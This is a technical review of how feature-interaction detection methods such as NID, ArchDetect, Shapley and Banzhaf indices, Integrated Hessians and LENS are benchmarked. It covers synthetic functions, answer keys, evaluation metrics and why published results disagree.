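where μᵢ and μⱼ are the features' means. With 5x₃·x₄ and inputs uniform between 0 and 1, both means are 0.5. At x₃ = 0.9 and x₄ = 0.8 the interaction is 5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6. At x₃ = 0.9 and x₄ = 0.2 it is −0.6, although the coefficient is positive.

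*How do features act in an individual prediction?* compares methods with this value in two ways: by correlation across predictions, and by the share of predictions where the signs agree. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, use relative squared error, which is the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared true values. These measures react very differently to simple mistakes:

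| Values the method reports | Correlation | Sign agreement | Relative squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All doubled | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All zero | Undefined | 0 | 1 |
| All with the wrong sign | −1 | 0 | 4 |

A method that reports every interaction at twice its true value has the same relative squared error as one that reports no interactions, but the first would be far more useful. Squaring also makes weak interactions almost irrelevant to the score. If the true values are 10 and 1, leaving out the weaker interaction adds only 1/101 to the relative squared error.

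Thies and colleagues mostly use the exact interaction indices of a trained model as their true values, which they compute for small problems by evaluating every combination of present and absent features. A low error therefore means that a fast approximation reproduces the index. It doesn't show whether the index itself picks out planted interactions.

### One prediction or the average of many

A pair can interact in the function as a whole but not at a particular prediction. In the example above, the interaction value is zero whenever x₃ is 0.5, whatever x₄ is. A method that reports zero there is correct, but a ranking measure counts it as a miss because the answer key marks (x₃, x₄) as interacting at every prediction.

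The same thing happens with a function in *How do features act in an individual prediction?* that equals 4x₁·x₂ when x₅ is above 0.5 and x₁ otherwise. At a prediction with x₅ = 0.3, the paper's method holds x₅ fixed and finds no interaction between x₁ and x₂. This is probably why the method's AUC was 0.990 instead of 1 even when the exact formulas were used as the model.

Scores usually improve when researchers average over predictions before ranking. On fitted models, the paper's own method and two Shapley-based ones had a precision at k of 0.86 to 0.95 for single predictions. After averaging, all three ranked every true pair above all the false ones in every scenario. Someone looking for a model's main interactions can therefore rely on the average, but in an explanation of a single prediction, such as one refused loan, roughly one top-ranked pair in ten may be wrong.

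The average has to use the absolute values of the local interactions, because the signed values cancel. For 5x₃·x₄ with independent features, positive and negative interactions are equally common and their mean is zero. But taking absolute values also stops errors from canceling, so a false pair whose score varies around zero gets a positive average. The true pairs rank first only if their averages are larger than those of the false pairs.

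### Sets of three or more

A key that splits larger interactions into pairs is the same for x₁·x₂·x₃ as for x₁·x₂ + x₁·x₃ + x₂·x₃, so you can't tell from a perfect AUC which structure the method found. Splitting also gives larger interactions more weight. The five-feature term in F9 supplies ten of its 15 true pairs, so missing that term counts ten times as much as missing (x₉, x₁₀).

Scoring whole sets avoids this. F5 then has four true interactions instead of eight, and each counts once. Tsang, Cheng and Liu compute top-rank recall this way and skip any reported set that is part of a larger true one. In x₁·x₂ + sin(x₂ + x₃ + x₄), suppose a method ranks (x₂, x₃) first, then (x₂, x₃, x₄), then (x₁, x₂). The first entry is skipped and the other two are the true interactions, so the recall is 1. If (x₁, x₃) came between the last two entries, the recall would be one half.

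A method that cannot report sets of three gets no credit for them under this rule. The fourth formula in *Can I Trust You More?* has 10x₁·x₂·x₃ as its only interaction, but one of the methods compared, a version of Shapley interactions for tree models, scores only pairs. Even if it ranked the three pairs within that interaction first, it could not find the interaction as the experiment defined it, though the same ranking would have been perfect if the answer key had listed pairs.

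## Why do methods disagree when the formula itself is the model?

When a method queries the formula directly, a badly trained network can't cause a wrong answer. Methods still disagree, sometimes completely, because the interaction between two features can depend on the values of all the other features, which researchers call the context. The common definitions of interaction differ in which contexts they include and how they combine the results. Some require far more contexts than a computer can check, so the method samples a few and may miss the ones that matter.

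### Twenty features that must all match

Tsang and colleagues produced an extreme disagreement when they tested ArchDetect, the part of Archipelago that finds interactions. They wrote four functions, each with 40 features, which form 780 pairs. The input to explain had every feature set to 1, and the baseline had every feature set to −1.

The first function contains ordinary products of two features. The other three use AND terms, which equal 1 if every feature in a group has its required value and −1 otherwise:

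- Both groups at 1: one term requires features 1 to 20 to be 1, and the other requires features 11 to 30 to be 1.
- One group at −1: one term requires features 1 to 20 to be −1, and the other requires features 11 to 30 to be 1.
- Mixed trio: one term requires x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = −1, and the other requires features 11 to 30 to be 1.

Each function also adds up all 40 features, so every feature has a main effect. The ranking AUCs were:

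| Function | ArchDetect | Two-way ANOVA | NID | Shapley interaction index | Shapley–Taylor index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Both groups at 1 | 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One group at −1 | 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Mixed trio | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Integrated Hessians also scored 1.0 on the products. It needs second derivatives, so it doesn't apply to the AND functions, which jump from one value to another.

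The products are easy because x₁·x₂ has the same four-corner difference in every context, but the difference for an AND term depends on the other features. Suppose a term requires 20 features, including x₁ and x₂, to be 1. If the other 18 are all 1, the term equals 1 when x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and −1 at the other three corners, so the difference is 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2. If even one of the 18 is −1, the term equals −1 at all four corners and the difference is zero. The interaction therefore appears in only one of the 2¹⁸ (262,144) possible settings of those 18 features.

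ANOVA and NID have a similar problem because they work from data. If the rows are random combinations of 1 and −1, a 20-feature AND equals 1 about once in a million rows. A dataset of 30,000 rows has roughly a 3% chance of containing such a row, and without one the term is constant in the data. NID also uses the weights of a network, so it is the only method here that still depends on training, but no network could learn this term from data in which it never changes.

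The mixed trio is much easier to find because only one other feature has to match, which happens in half of all random contexts. But it hardly affects the score because it supplies only three of that function's 193 true pairs. A method that ranks those three first and orders the other 190 at random gets an AUC of 0.51, the same as both Shapley indices.

### Definition or sampling?

By definition, the Shapley indices can detect large AND terms. The Shapley interaction index gives equal weight to each possible number of other features present, and then to each set of that size. Under this weighting, all 18 other features are present with probability 1/19. The exact index is therefore 2/19, or about 0.11, for a pair in the AND term and zero for a false pair, so an exact calculation would have ranked every true pair first.

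The Shapley–Taylor index gives a smaller value. It puts the features in random order and measures a pair's difference when only the features that come before both are present. All 18 other features come before the pair in one ordering out of 190, so the exact value is 2/190, or about 0.01. That is still above zero, and the AUC would again be 1.

Thies and colleagues list the weights that different indices give to larger terms. These weights can vary widely. The Banzhaf interaction index counts every context equally, so each other feature is as likely to be present as absent. This makes a pair's share of a 20-feature term 1/2¹⁸ instead of 1/19. The exact Banzhaf index would also rank the pairs correctly, but no realistic sample would reveal the difference between them.

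The scores near 0.5 for the Shapley indices therefore almost certainly come from sampling too few contexts, or from sampling them in a way that rarely picks the useful ones. Thies and colleagues' estimator chooses the number of present features uniformly at random, so about one sample in 21 would include all 20 features of an AND term. A modern implementation might do far better on these functions than the 2020 results suggest.

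### Why only two contexts?

ArchDetect avoids sampling by checking just two contexts, the input's own values and the baseline. Only one in 262,144 contexts reveals the interaction in a 20-feature term. That context is the input's own values for the terms that require every feature to be 1, and the baseline for the term that requires every feature to be −1.

Tsang and colleagues chose the input's own values because they regard an important interaction as one that several features of the input create together. In their example, the ear, nose and fur in a picture of a cat jointly produce the classification, so the fur has to be present when measuring the interaction between the ear and the nose. Archipelago also assigns each group of features a contribution, which it measures against the baseline. Using the baseline as a second context helps these contributions add up to the difference between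 the prediction and the baseline output.

They leave out all other contexts, assuming that no combination of more than three features has a special effect when it mixes input and baseline features. This is plausible for text, where the baseline replaces words with a blank token, because there is little reason to expect a special effect from "bad", "terrible" and "horrible" together with one blank. The assumption is harder to defend for a table of customers whose baseline is an average customer, because an average age or income is as meaningful as any other value.

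For 40 features, the two contexts require 1,642 evaluations of the function, compared with about a trillion for every combination of input and baseline values.

But the test functions fit these two contexts exactly. Tsang and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the interactions "suited for the desired contexts" and explaining that the other methods fail because they were not designed to detect such interactions. The perfect scores confirm that ArchDetect works as designed, but they are weak evidence that it would beat the other methods on functions that someone else had chosen.

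A small change to the mixed trio reverses the result. Suppose a function of 40 features has main effects and one AND term, which requires x₁ = x₂ = 1 and x₃ = x₄ = −1. ArchDetect finds (x₁, x₂) in the baseline context, where x₃ and x₄ are both −1, and (x₃, x₄) in the input's context, where x₁ and x₂ are both 1. It misses (x₁, x₃), which interacts only when x₂ is 1 and x₄ is −1, because neither context has those values. It misses (x₁, x₄), (x₂, x₃) and (x₂, x₄) for the same reason. These four true pairs get a score of zero, so ArchDetect's AUC is 0.67, and it reports two separate pairs instead of one group of four. Each of the six pairs interacts in a quarter of random contexts, so a few dozen samples would be enough for a perfect ranking.

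### One product, five scores

Large AND terms are an unusual test, but the choice of context matters for a product of three features as well. Take x₁·x₂·x₃ with the input at (1, 1, 1) and the baseline at (−1, −1, −1). The four-corner difference for (x₁, x₂) is 4 when x₃ is 1 and −4 when x₃ is −1. Different definitions combine these two numbers in different ways:

| Definition | Treatment of x₃ | Score for (x₁, x₂) |
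|---|---|---|
| Möbius interaction | Always at the baseline | −4 |
| Difference at the input | Always at the input's value | 4 |
| Shapley interaction index | Equal weight on both | 0 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | Two thirds baseline, one third input | −4/3 |
| ArchDetect | Squares both rescaled differences, then averages | 1 |

All five are correct by their own definitions, and they don't even agree on the sign. The Banzhaf index also gives zero here.

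H-squared is also zero if x₃ averages zero over the data, for the same reason that it misses the three-feature product in F5. ArchDetect avoids this cancellation because it squares the differences before averaging them.

A user can also avoid this problem by asking for sets of three. For x₁, x₂ and x₃, the eight-corner calculation and the Shapley interaction index both give 8. The index misses the interaction only when the user restricts the output to pairs.

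Less artificial functions produce milder versions of this disagreement. One is the function from *How do features act in an individual prediction?* that equals 4x₁·x₂ when x₅ is above 0.5 and x₁ otherwise. The paper's method keeps x₅ at the input's value, whereas the Shapley interaction index also counts contexts in which x₅ varies over the data. At x₁ = x₂ = 0.9, the two definitions give:

| Value of x₅ | x₅ kept at its value | Shapley interaction index |
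|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.48 |

When x₅ is 0.3, zero is the better answer if we want to know how the function behaves with x₅ fixed, but 0.16 is better if we treat x₅ as another input that could have been different. The paper's answer key favors the second choice. This is consistent with the results on the exact formulas, where k-SII, a version of the Shapley interaction index, achieved a perfect AUC and the paper's own method fell just short.

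### The same score for opposite logic

People who agree on the definition and the contexts can still misread the result, because very different functions can produce the same number. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* gives an example with two features drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. An OR function equals 1 if at least one feature is above 0.5, and an AND function equals 1 only if both are. The OR function's input has both features high, while the AND function's input has x₁ high and x₂ low.

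| Average output or effect | OR, both high | AND, x₁ high and x₂ low |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature fixed | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Only x₁ fixed | 1 | 0.5 |
| Only x₂ fixed | 1 | 0 |
| Both fixed | 1 | 0 |
| Interaction | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Effect of x₁ alone | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Effect of x₁ once x₂ is fixed | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of x₂ alone | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The interaction is −0.25 for both functions, and x₁ adds nothing in either. In the OR function this is because x₂ is already sufficient, while in the AND function x₂ blocks x₁, and raising x₂ would change the output. These are opposite situations for a person deciding what to change, but only the last row distinguishes them, since the effects of x₁ don't either.

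The paper turns this observation into six labels for how a feature acts in a prediction. It compares the feature's effect alone with its effect in context, meaning with all other features at the input's values:

- An inactive feature has no relevant effect either way.
- A standalone feature has about the same effect alone and in context.
- An amplified feature has a stronger effect in context.
- A reversed feature has effects in opposite directions.
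- A redundant feature has a weaker effect in context, and the other features by themselves reproduce at least half of what it loses.
- A gated feature also has a weaker effect in context, but the other features don't make up for the loss.

To test the labels, the paper used functions and inputs for which the right label follows from the logic, such as "redundant" for an OR function with both features high. This experiment involved random forests, boosted trees and neural networks fitted to the functions, so some of the errors may come from the models. Pooled over the models, the share of correct labels was:

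| Method | Amplified | Gated | Redundant | Reversed | Standalone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's method | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| k-SII, sign and size only | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| k-SII plus the effect of all other features | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| k-SII plus the partner's effect | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The zeros were unavoidable for this version of k-SII, because the sign and size of an interaction can't distinguish gating from redundancy, as the OR and AND example proves. Half of the test cases were of these two kinds, which limited its overall accuracy to about 0.50. The third row is more informative because it shows that k-SII does about as well as the paper's method once it also uses the combined effect of the other features, with an overall accuracy of 0.88 to 0.91 against 0.86 to 0.88. This information was already available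 from Shapley values, but an interaction score alone leaves it out.

The answer key for the labels is also open to dispute. One test function equals 3x₁ when x₂ is above 0.5 and zero otherwise, and the key labels x₁ as gated whenever x₂ is low. When both features are 0.2, fixing x₁ alone lowers the average output from 0.75 to 0.3, and fixing x₂ alone lowers it to zero. The low value of x₂ accounts for the whole drop by itself, so x₁ is redundant under the paper's own rules. Both labels are reasonable, because x₂ blocks x₁ and either low value alone lowers the average output. The definition of the case does not exclude such inputs. If the test included them, they would explain part of the low score for gated features without any fault in the fitted models.

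### Random games with known coefficients

Researchers can also avoid feature values altogether by inventing a cooperative game whose interactions they know. A cooperative game assigns a worth to each set of players. When researchers use a game to explain a prediction, the players are features and a set's worth is the model's output with only those features present.

Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) do this in *shapiq*, a software library for computing Shapley interactions. A program picks random sets of players and gives each a random coefficient between −1 and 1. A group's worth is the sum of the coefficients of all the chosen sets it fully contains. Their games have 15, 30 or 50 players, 30 or 150 chosen sets, and sets of up to 5, 15 or 25 players. Checking every group in a 50-player game would be impossible, but the exact value of every index can be calculated from the coefficients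 by simple addition.

A tiny game shows what "exact" means here. Players 1 and 2 together are worth 0.8, and having players 1, 2, 3 and 4 all present takes away 0.6. The exact pair interactions are:

| Index | Players 1 and 2 | Players 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Möbius interaction | 0.8 | 0 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Banzhaf interaction index | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.6 | −0.2 |

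The indices differ in how much of the four-player effect they assign to each pair. The Möbius interaction assigns that effect only to the full set of four.

The benchmark scores each estimate against the index it is meant to estimate, so an estimate of 0.6 is exactly right for the Shapley interaction index and wrong for the other three. These games therefore measure estimation error but don't show which index a user should want. Muschalik and colleagues warn that people can misinterpret interactions by choosing the wrong index for their purpose.

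Thies and colleagues test their estimator, ProxySHAP, on two games of the same type. One has 70 players and 30 chosen sets of up to five players, and the other has 90 players and ten sets of up to ten. ProxySHAP fits an ensemble of decision trees to a sample of groups, then calculates the index exactly from the trees. An optional correction estimates what the trees missed. Across their whole benchmark, which mostly uses trained models, the correction improved estimates of pair interactions in small games but could make estimates of higher-order interactions worse. They recommend it mainly for games with fewer than 30 players. These findings are useful to people who have already chosen an index.

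Thies and colleagues worried that a method built on trees has an advantage when the model to explain is also made of trees. They cite the random games among the cases that avoid this problem. But the games may still favor tree-based methods, because a tree can easily represent a set of five players by using five splits in a row to isolate the groups that contain all of them.

In one experiment with *shapiq*, Muschalik and colleagues compared the indices on games with a single interaction. They used a weighted error to measure how well explanations limited to small sets could reproduce the worth of every group. The explanations did worse as the interaction got larger. Like ArchDetect, Faith-Shap shares a design with the test. It is defined as the explanation that minimizes this same error, so it naturally does best on this measure.

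### Networks built by hand

A formula has no weights or hidden units, so we can't use it to test methods that depend on them. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) instead set a network's weights by hand so that it computes a chosen rule exactly. They pair each network with data for the same rule.

Lee and colleagues' main argument is that an answer key derived from the data may be wrong for the model a researcher happens to train, because many different models can fit the same data equally well while working in different ways. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect. Lee and colleagues conclude that such a key is trustworthy only if the model was built to follow it.

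They test methods that score single features, so their results apply only indirectly to interaction methods. Several of their rules are interactions, though. In one, a binary feature switches the weight of a numerical feature. Others are AND and OR functions of ten features. The table gives the mean squared error against the key, first for the hand-built network and then for a network trained on the same data. Integrated Gradients and input times gradient use the network's derivatives, while the other two methods estimate Shapley values.

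| Method | Switched weight | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 / 0.084 | 0.000 / 0.044 | 0.000 / 0.034 |
| Input times gradient | 0.000 / 0.124 | 0.094 / 0.066 | 3.287 / 0.066 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.073 / 0.074 | 0.010 / 0.045 | 0.010 / 0.034 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.128 / 0.131 | 0.355 / 0.187 | 0.352 / 0.180 |

Integrated Gradients matches the key on all three hand-built networks but on none of the trained ones, which supports the argument. The trained AND network still predicts almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of 0.001. But its training data contain only the values 1 and −1, so they don't determine what the network computes between those values, where Integrated Gradients takes its measurements.

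Even for a hand-built network, researchers must choose how to define the answer key. Lee and colleagues derive theirs by replacing inputs with a baseline value. Shapley values divide a joint effect among the features that produce it, so they don't match a key that divides it differently. This probably explains why Shapley value sampling has nearly the same error on both networks with the switched weight. KernelSHAP estimates the same Shapley values, so its much larger errors on the hand-built AND and OR networks must have another source, probably too few samples.

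Hand-built networks are also useful for exposing software bugs. In one such network, some features couldn't affect the predicted class, but DeepLIFT, another method that works backwards through the network, gave them large scores. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalization step that a popular library applied in the wrong place. Moving the step to the right place reduced the error from 62.9 to zero.

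The weakness of this approach is that a hand-built network may be wired unlike any trained one. Input times gradient has an error of 3.287 on the hand-built OR network and 0.066 on the trained version. Three gradient-based methods also did worse on the hand-built network in a test where one set of features cancels the effect of another. Lee and colleagues suggest that the hand-built wiring forces the gradients to zero exactly where features cancel, whereas a trained network spreads the cancellation over many units. NID and Integrated Hessians also depend on weights and derivatives, so wiring a hand-built network differently could change their scores even if its output stayed the same.

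## How well do methods find interactions that a trained model had to learn?

People apply interaction methods to trained models, so most researchers test the methods on trained models too. In these tests, a method can miss an interaction because the method is flawed or because the model never learned the interaction. The same method has ranked near the top in one comparison and well behind other methods in another, partly because the tests differ so much.

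### The standard experiment

When Tsang and colleagues tested NID on F5, they went through these steps:

1. Draw 30,000 rows of ten features and calculate F5 for each row.
2. Train a neural network on a third of the rows. Use another third to decide when to stop training and how strongly to penalize large weights, and keep the last third to check the predictions.
3. Apply the method to the network to get a score for each of the 45 pairs.
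4. Compare the scores with the answer key, in this case by calculating the ranking AUC.
5. Repeat with newly trained networks and average the results.

The comparison in step 4 assumes that the network has learned the interactions in the key. Researchers check this by measuring prediction error, but a small error doesn't guarantee it. When Liu and colleagues tested their method, PID, on F1–F10, every network's mean squared error was below 0.003. F7's five-feature term, 1/(1 + (x₄·x₅·x₆·x₇·x₈)²), has a variance of at most 0.0003 when the inputs run from −1 to 1, so a network could replace it with a constant and still have an error below 0.003. Nine of F7's 14 true pairs interact only through this term, so a method that missed all nine might be describing the network correctly.

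### How NID reads a network's weights

A hidden unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a nonlinear function such as the ReLU. Two features can interact only if they both feed into some hidden unit, because the network's last step is a plain weighted sum. NID looks for such units in the first hidden layer. Its score for features i and j is

score(i, j) = Σₛ zₛ · min(|wₛᵢ|, |wₛⱼ|)

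The sum runs over the units s of the first hidden layer, and wₛᵢ is the weight from feature i to unit s. The factor zₛ is the unit's downstream influence. NID calculates it by multiplying the absolute weights along each path from the unit to the output and adding up the products. Tsang and colleagues prove that, for ReLU and similar activation functions, zₛ is an upper limit on how fast the output changes with the unit's value.

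Take a network with three features and two units in its first hidden layer:

| Unit | Weight of x₁ | Weight of x₂ | Weight of x₃ | Downstream influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 2 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1 |

The pair (x₁, x₂) scores 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.1 = 1.7, mostly because of unit A. The pair (x₂, x₃) scores 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.6 = 0.8, and (x₁, x₃) scores 0.3.

NID uses the smaller weight because a unit that ignores one of the features can't make the two interact, however large the other weight is. Tsang and colleagues also support this choice with a calculation. They take a single unit, max(0, a₁x₁ + a₂x₂), and find the quadratic function that fits it best for inputs between −1 and 1. If m is the smaller of the two absolute weights and M the larger, the coefficient of x₁·x₂ has the size

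¾ · (1 − m²/(5M²)) · m

The factor in front of the final m is always between 0.6 and 0.75, so the interaction is nearly proportional to the smaller weight.

That calculation depends on the inputs' range. If both weights are positive and the inputs run from 0 to 1, this unit is a plain weighted sum. NID still gives the pair the same score because it does not use the data.

Units can also cancel each other. Tsang and colleagues give the example max(0, s) − max(0, −s), where s is a weighted sum of x₁ and x₂. This always equals s, which has no interaction, but NID discards the minus sign and adds the two units' scores. Tsang and colleagues consider exact cancellation highly unlikely in a trained network, but partial cancellation would still make the score too high.

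### NID's original results

Tsang and colleagues, who presented NID at a conference in 2018, compared it with four older methods. Additive Groves and ANOVA were two of them. RuleFit is Friedman and Popescu's ensemble of rules, which they use with H-squared. Hierarchical lasso is a regression with product terms and a penalty that removes weak ones. The ranking AUCs were:

| Method | Mean of F1–F10 | F1 | F2 | F5 | F7 |
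|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NID, ordinary network | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| NID, separate networks for main effects | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Additive Groves | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| RuleFit | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| ANOVA | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Hierarchical lasso | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

ANOVA is almost perfect on F1 but slightly below chance on F2, although both functions have the same 11 true pairs. F2 modifies F1 with absolute values and other small changes that let the inputs run from −1 to 1. Its first term contains √(2|x₃|), which is the same for x₃ and −x₃. A product such as x₁·x₃ changes sign with x₃, so a regression on products can't represent this interaction. ANOVA and hierarchical lasso both rely on such products, so their low averages mainly reflect the suite's many interactions of other shapes.

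Additive Groves is a more serious competitor because it places no restriction on an interaction's shape. Its lower average AUC comes from F5 and F6. On the other eight functions, it averages 0.93, while NID averages 0.91 with the ordinary network and 0.93 with the version that has separate main-effect networks. Tsang and colleagues suggest that its regression trees may be too limited for some of the functions. In a separate experiment with noise, NID had similar top-rank recall to Additive Groves and ran orders of magnitude faster. A researcher with ten features and plenty of time would therefore have had little reason to prefer NID, but its speed matters a great deal with hundreds of features.

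### Tuning on the test suite

NID uses the smaller weight partly because that choice did best in a test. Tsang and colleagues tried six ways of combining the weights, from the maximum to the minimum, on F1–F10, and counted how many correct interactions each version ranked before its first error. They then compared NID with the older methods on the same ten functions.

This gives NID an advantage over the other methods, since nobody used the known interactions in these functions to choose their settings. Testing on new random data doesn't remove the advantage, because a rule can suit the ten formulas themselves. Choosing the rule on some functions and reporting the AUC on others would be fairer.

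The advantage may well be small. Tsang and colleagues had already argued against three of the six options, because the maximum, the root mean square and the arithmetic mean all give a pair a positive score when one weight is zero. The calculation for a single unit also supports the minimum without using the suite. Tsang and colleagues chose the strength of the weight penalty by prediction error, which doesn't depend on the known interactions.

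Results from outside the suite are a better check, and they are mixed. In one test with 1,000 features and 950 true pairs, all of them products, NID's AUC was 0.984, which is strong for a search through 499,500 pairs. But at that AUC, an average of about 8,000 false pairs rank above each true pair, so the top of the list may be much worse than the AUC suggests.

Another test had 200 features, a yes-or-no outcome, and interactions of two to five features. NID found only 19% to 30% of the true interactions of each size, while Shooter, a regression method built for products of features, found at least 96%. The test favored Shooter because the true interactions were products. It also put NID at a disadvantage, because NID's search for larger interactions tends to return nested sets of features, and the true sets weren't nested.

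### Do the scores match the true strengths?

Janizek and colleagues tested Integrated Hessians on a different question, whether a method puts interactions in the right order of strength. They drew five independent features from a normal distribution and used all ten possible pairs:

y = 10x₁x₂ − 9x₁x₃ + 8x₁x₄ − … − x₄x₅

A second formula replaced each product of two features with the larger or smaller of the two, as in 10·max(x₁, x₂). The researchers trained a network on each dataset until it explained more than 99% of the variance, then calculated the rank correlation between the reported and true interactions. A rank correlation is 1 if two orderings agree completely and around 0 if they are unrelated.

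| Method | Products, whole dataset | Products, single inputs | Max and min, whole dataset | Max and min, single inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Second derivative at the input | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 | −0.09 |
| NID | 0.86 | n/a | 0.88 | n/a |

The third row shows how the two kinds of explanation differ. The mixed second derivative of 10x₁x₂ is 10 everywhere, so it gives the right order for the dataset as a whole. At a single input, though, the term contributes 10x₁x₂, which may be large, small or negative, while the derivative is still 10.

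With a baseline of zero, Integrated Hessians scores a term c·xᵢ·xⱼ as exactly c·xᵢ·xⱼ/4, so on an accurate network it must rank the products in nearly the right order. NID has no such guarantee, and 0.86 is a respectable result for a method that uses only the weights. But all ten pairs interact, so the test can't show whether a method would report interactions that don't exist.

The low scores in the last column probably reflect problems with the answer key more than problems with the methods. The key appears to use each term's whole contribution, including main effects. At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the term 10·max(x₁, x₂) contributes 20. With a baseline of zero, its four-corner difference is 20 − 20 − 10 + 0 = −10. A method that calculated this interaction perfectly would report a negative number where the key has a positive one.

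In the journal version, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee emphasize another test. They planted interactions in 20 of the 45 possible pairs of ten features and trained a network. For each method, they then removed interactions in the order the method ranked them and retrained the network after each removal. To remove an interaction, they multiplied its term in the data by random noise. The prediction error rises fastest if the method ranks the largest terms first. On all five shapes of interaction they tried, Integrated Hessians did as well as two Shapley indices and better than ArchDetect, NID and the plain second derivative.

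This test puts NID at a disadvantage because it has one ranking of pairs for the whole dataset, while the other methods can remove a different pair for each row, depending on which term is largest there. The result is a good reason to choose Integrated Hessians for explaining single predictions, but a weak one for finding a model's main interactions. Averaging over baselines drawn from the training data worked better than using any single baseline tested.

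*Can I Trust You More?* proposes MAHE, a method for explaining single predictions. MAHE's search was easier because each formula contained only one interaction.

### How much noise can a method tolerate?

Nearly all these experiments use data with little or no noise, but Cui, Marttinen and Kaski (2019) varied the signal-to-noise ratio, starting from zero, in *Learning Global Pairwise Interactions with Bayesian Neural Networks*. Their formula has eight features and seven interactions of different shapes, each between neighboring features, so seven of the 28 possible pairs interact. They trained on 20,000 rows and recorded how each method ranked each interacting pair.

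Cui and colleagues' own method, Group Expected Hessian, starts from the mixed second derivative at each data point. They divide the data into groups of similar points, average the derivatives within each group, and then take absolute values, to limit both the cancellation of opposite signs and the build-up of small errors. They use a Bayesian neural network, which has a range of plausible values for each weight, so each interaction score comes with a measure of uncertainty.

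With 11 groups, the method found the true pairs at lower signal-to-noise ratios than NID, a Shapley score for tree models and a lasso regression on products. It came close to an oracle regression that knew the correct shape of every true interaction. The Shapley score did very well on most pairs but missed two of the seven. Cui and colleagues ran NID on the average weights of the Bayesian network instead of a network trained with NID's own penalty, so the comparison fairly tests NID on someone else's network but doesn't show how well NID can do.

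They also prove that the error in their scores is at most proportional to the network's prediction error. With a single group, this is because each feature in their formula is uniform over a range of width 1, so the average mixed derivative equals the four-corner difference at the ends of the two ranges. If the network is always within ε of the formula, that difference is wrong by at most 4ε. NID has no such bound, because networks with very different weights can make the same predictions.

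A poor model should therefore limit how well any method can find interactions. Cui and colleagues saw this when they added one artificial interaction at a time to three real datasets. On California house prices and bicycle rentals, their method with a single group was best or tied for best. On the third dataset, about the energy efficiency of buildings, the tree-based Shapley score and the lasso did better. That dataset has only around 600 rows, which they say are too few to train a good network.

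### The 2026 comparison

In November 2026, Gao and Sun compared 11 methods on 12 functions, training models with 32 random seeds for each. Ten of the functions were F1–F10, one was an older benchmark by Friedman, and one was a smooth design. Their method, LENS, ranks feature pairs by the numerator of H-squared. TreeSHAP calculates Shapley interaction values directly from the structure of a tree ensemble.

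| Method | Model | Recall in the top 15 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LENS | Neural network | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Hessians | Neural network | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| NID | Neural network | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| LENS | Boosted trees | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| TreeSHAP | Boosted trees | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| H-squared | Boosted trees | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The leading methods are too close to rank. LENS is ahead by one or two hundredths in a test its own developers designed. It works on both kinds of model, whereas Integrated Hessians needs derivatives and TreeSHAP needs trees. H-squared did badly because it divides by a total that includes the main effects.

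Gao and Sun also tested several methods using their reference implementations. TreeSHAP-IQ, which calculates Shapley interactions exactly for trees, had a recall of 0.87. SHAP-IQ, which estimates them by sampling, had 0.72, and Faith-Shap had 0.56. Archipelago, which had perfect AUCs on its developers' own functions, reached 0.77 here with an average precision of 0.63.

It is tempting to read NID's results as a fall from 0.92 to 0.67, but almost everything about the test had changed:

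| | Original NID test | Gao and Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | F1–F10 | F1–F10 and two others |
| Range of the inputs in F2–F10 | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Candidate pairs in F1–F10 | 45 | 435 |
| Rows of data | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| Nonlinear function in the network | ReLU | Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU |
| Measure | Ranking AUC | Recall in the top 15 and average precision |

The choice of measure alone could explain the gap. On F3, a method that ranked six of the nine true pairs in places 1 to 6 and the other three in places 50 to 52 would have a recall of 0.67 but an AUC of 0.97.

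The new range probably hurts NID as well, because with inputs between 0 and 1 more units may stay on one side of their bend, where they add little or no interaction. Integrated Hessians needed the smooth network because a ReLU network's second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Gao and Sun don't mention the weight penalty that Tsang and colleagues tuned for NID, and without it a network may keep many small weights that NID counts as weak interactions. The two experiments therefore can't show that NID got worse or that the original result was wrong.

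LENS, Integrated Hessians and NID all examined the same trained networks. When LENS ranks a true pair near the top, the network must have learned that interaction, so training can't explain why NID misses it. The difference between 0.95 and 0.67 comes from how the methods detect interactions in the network.

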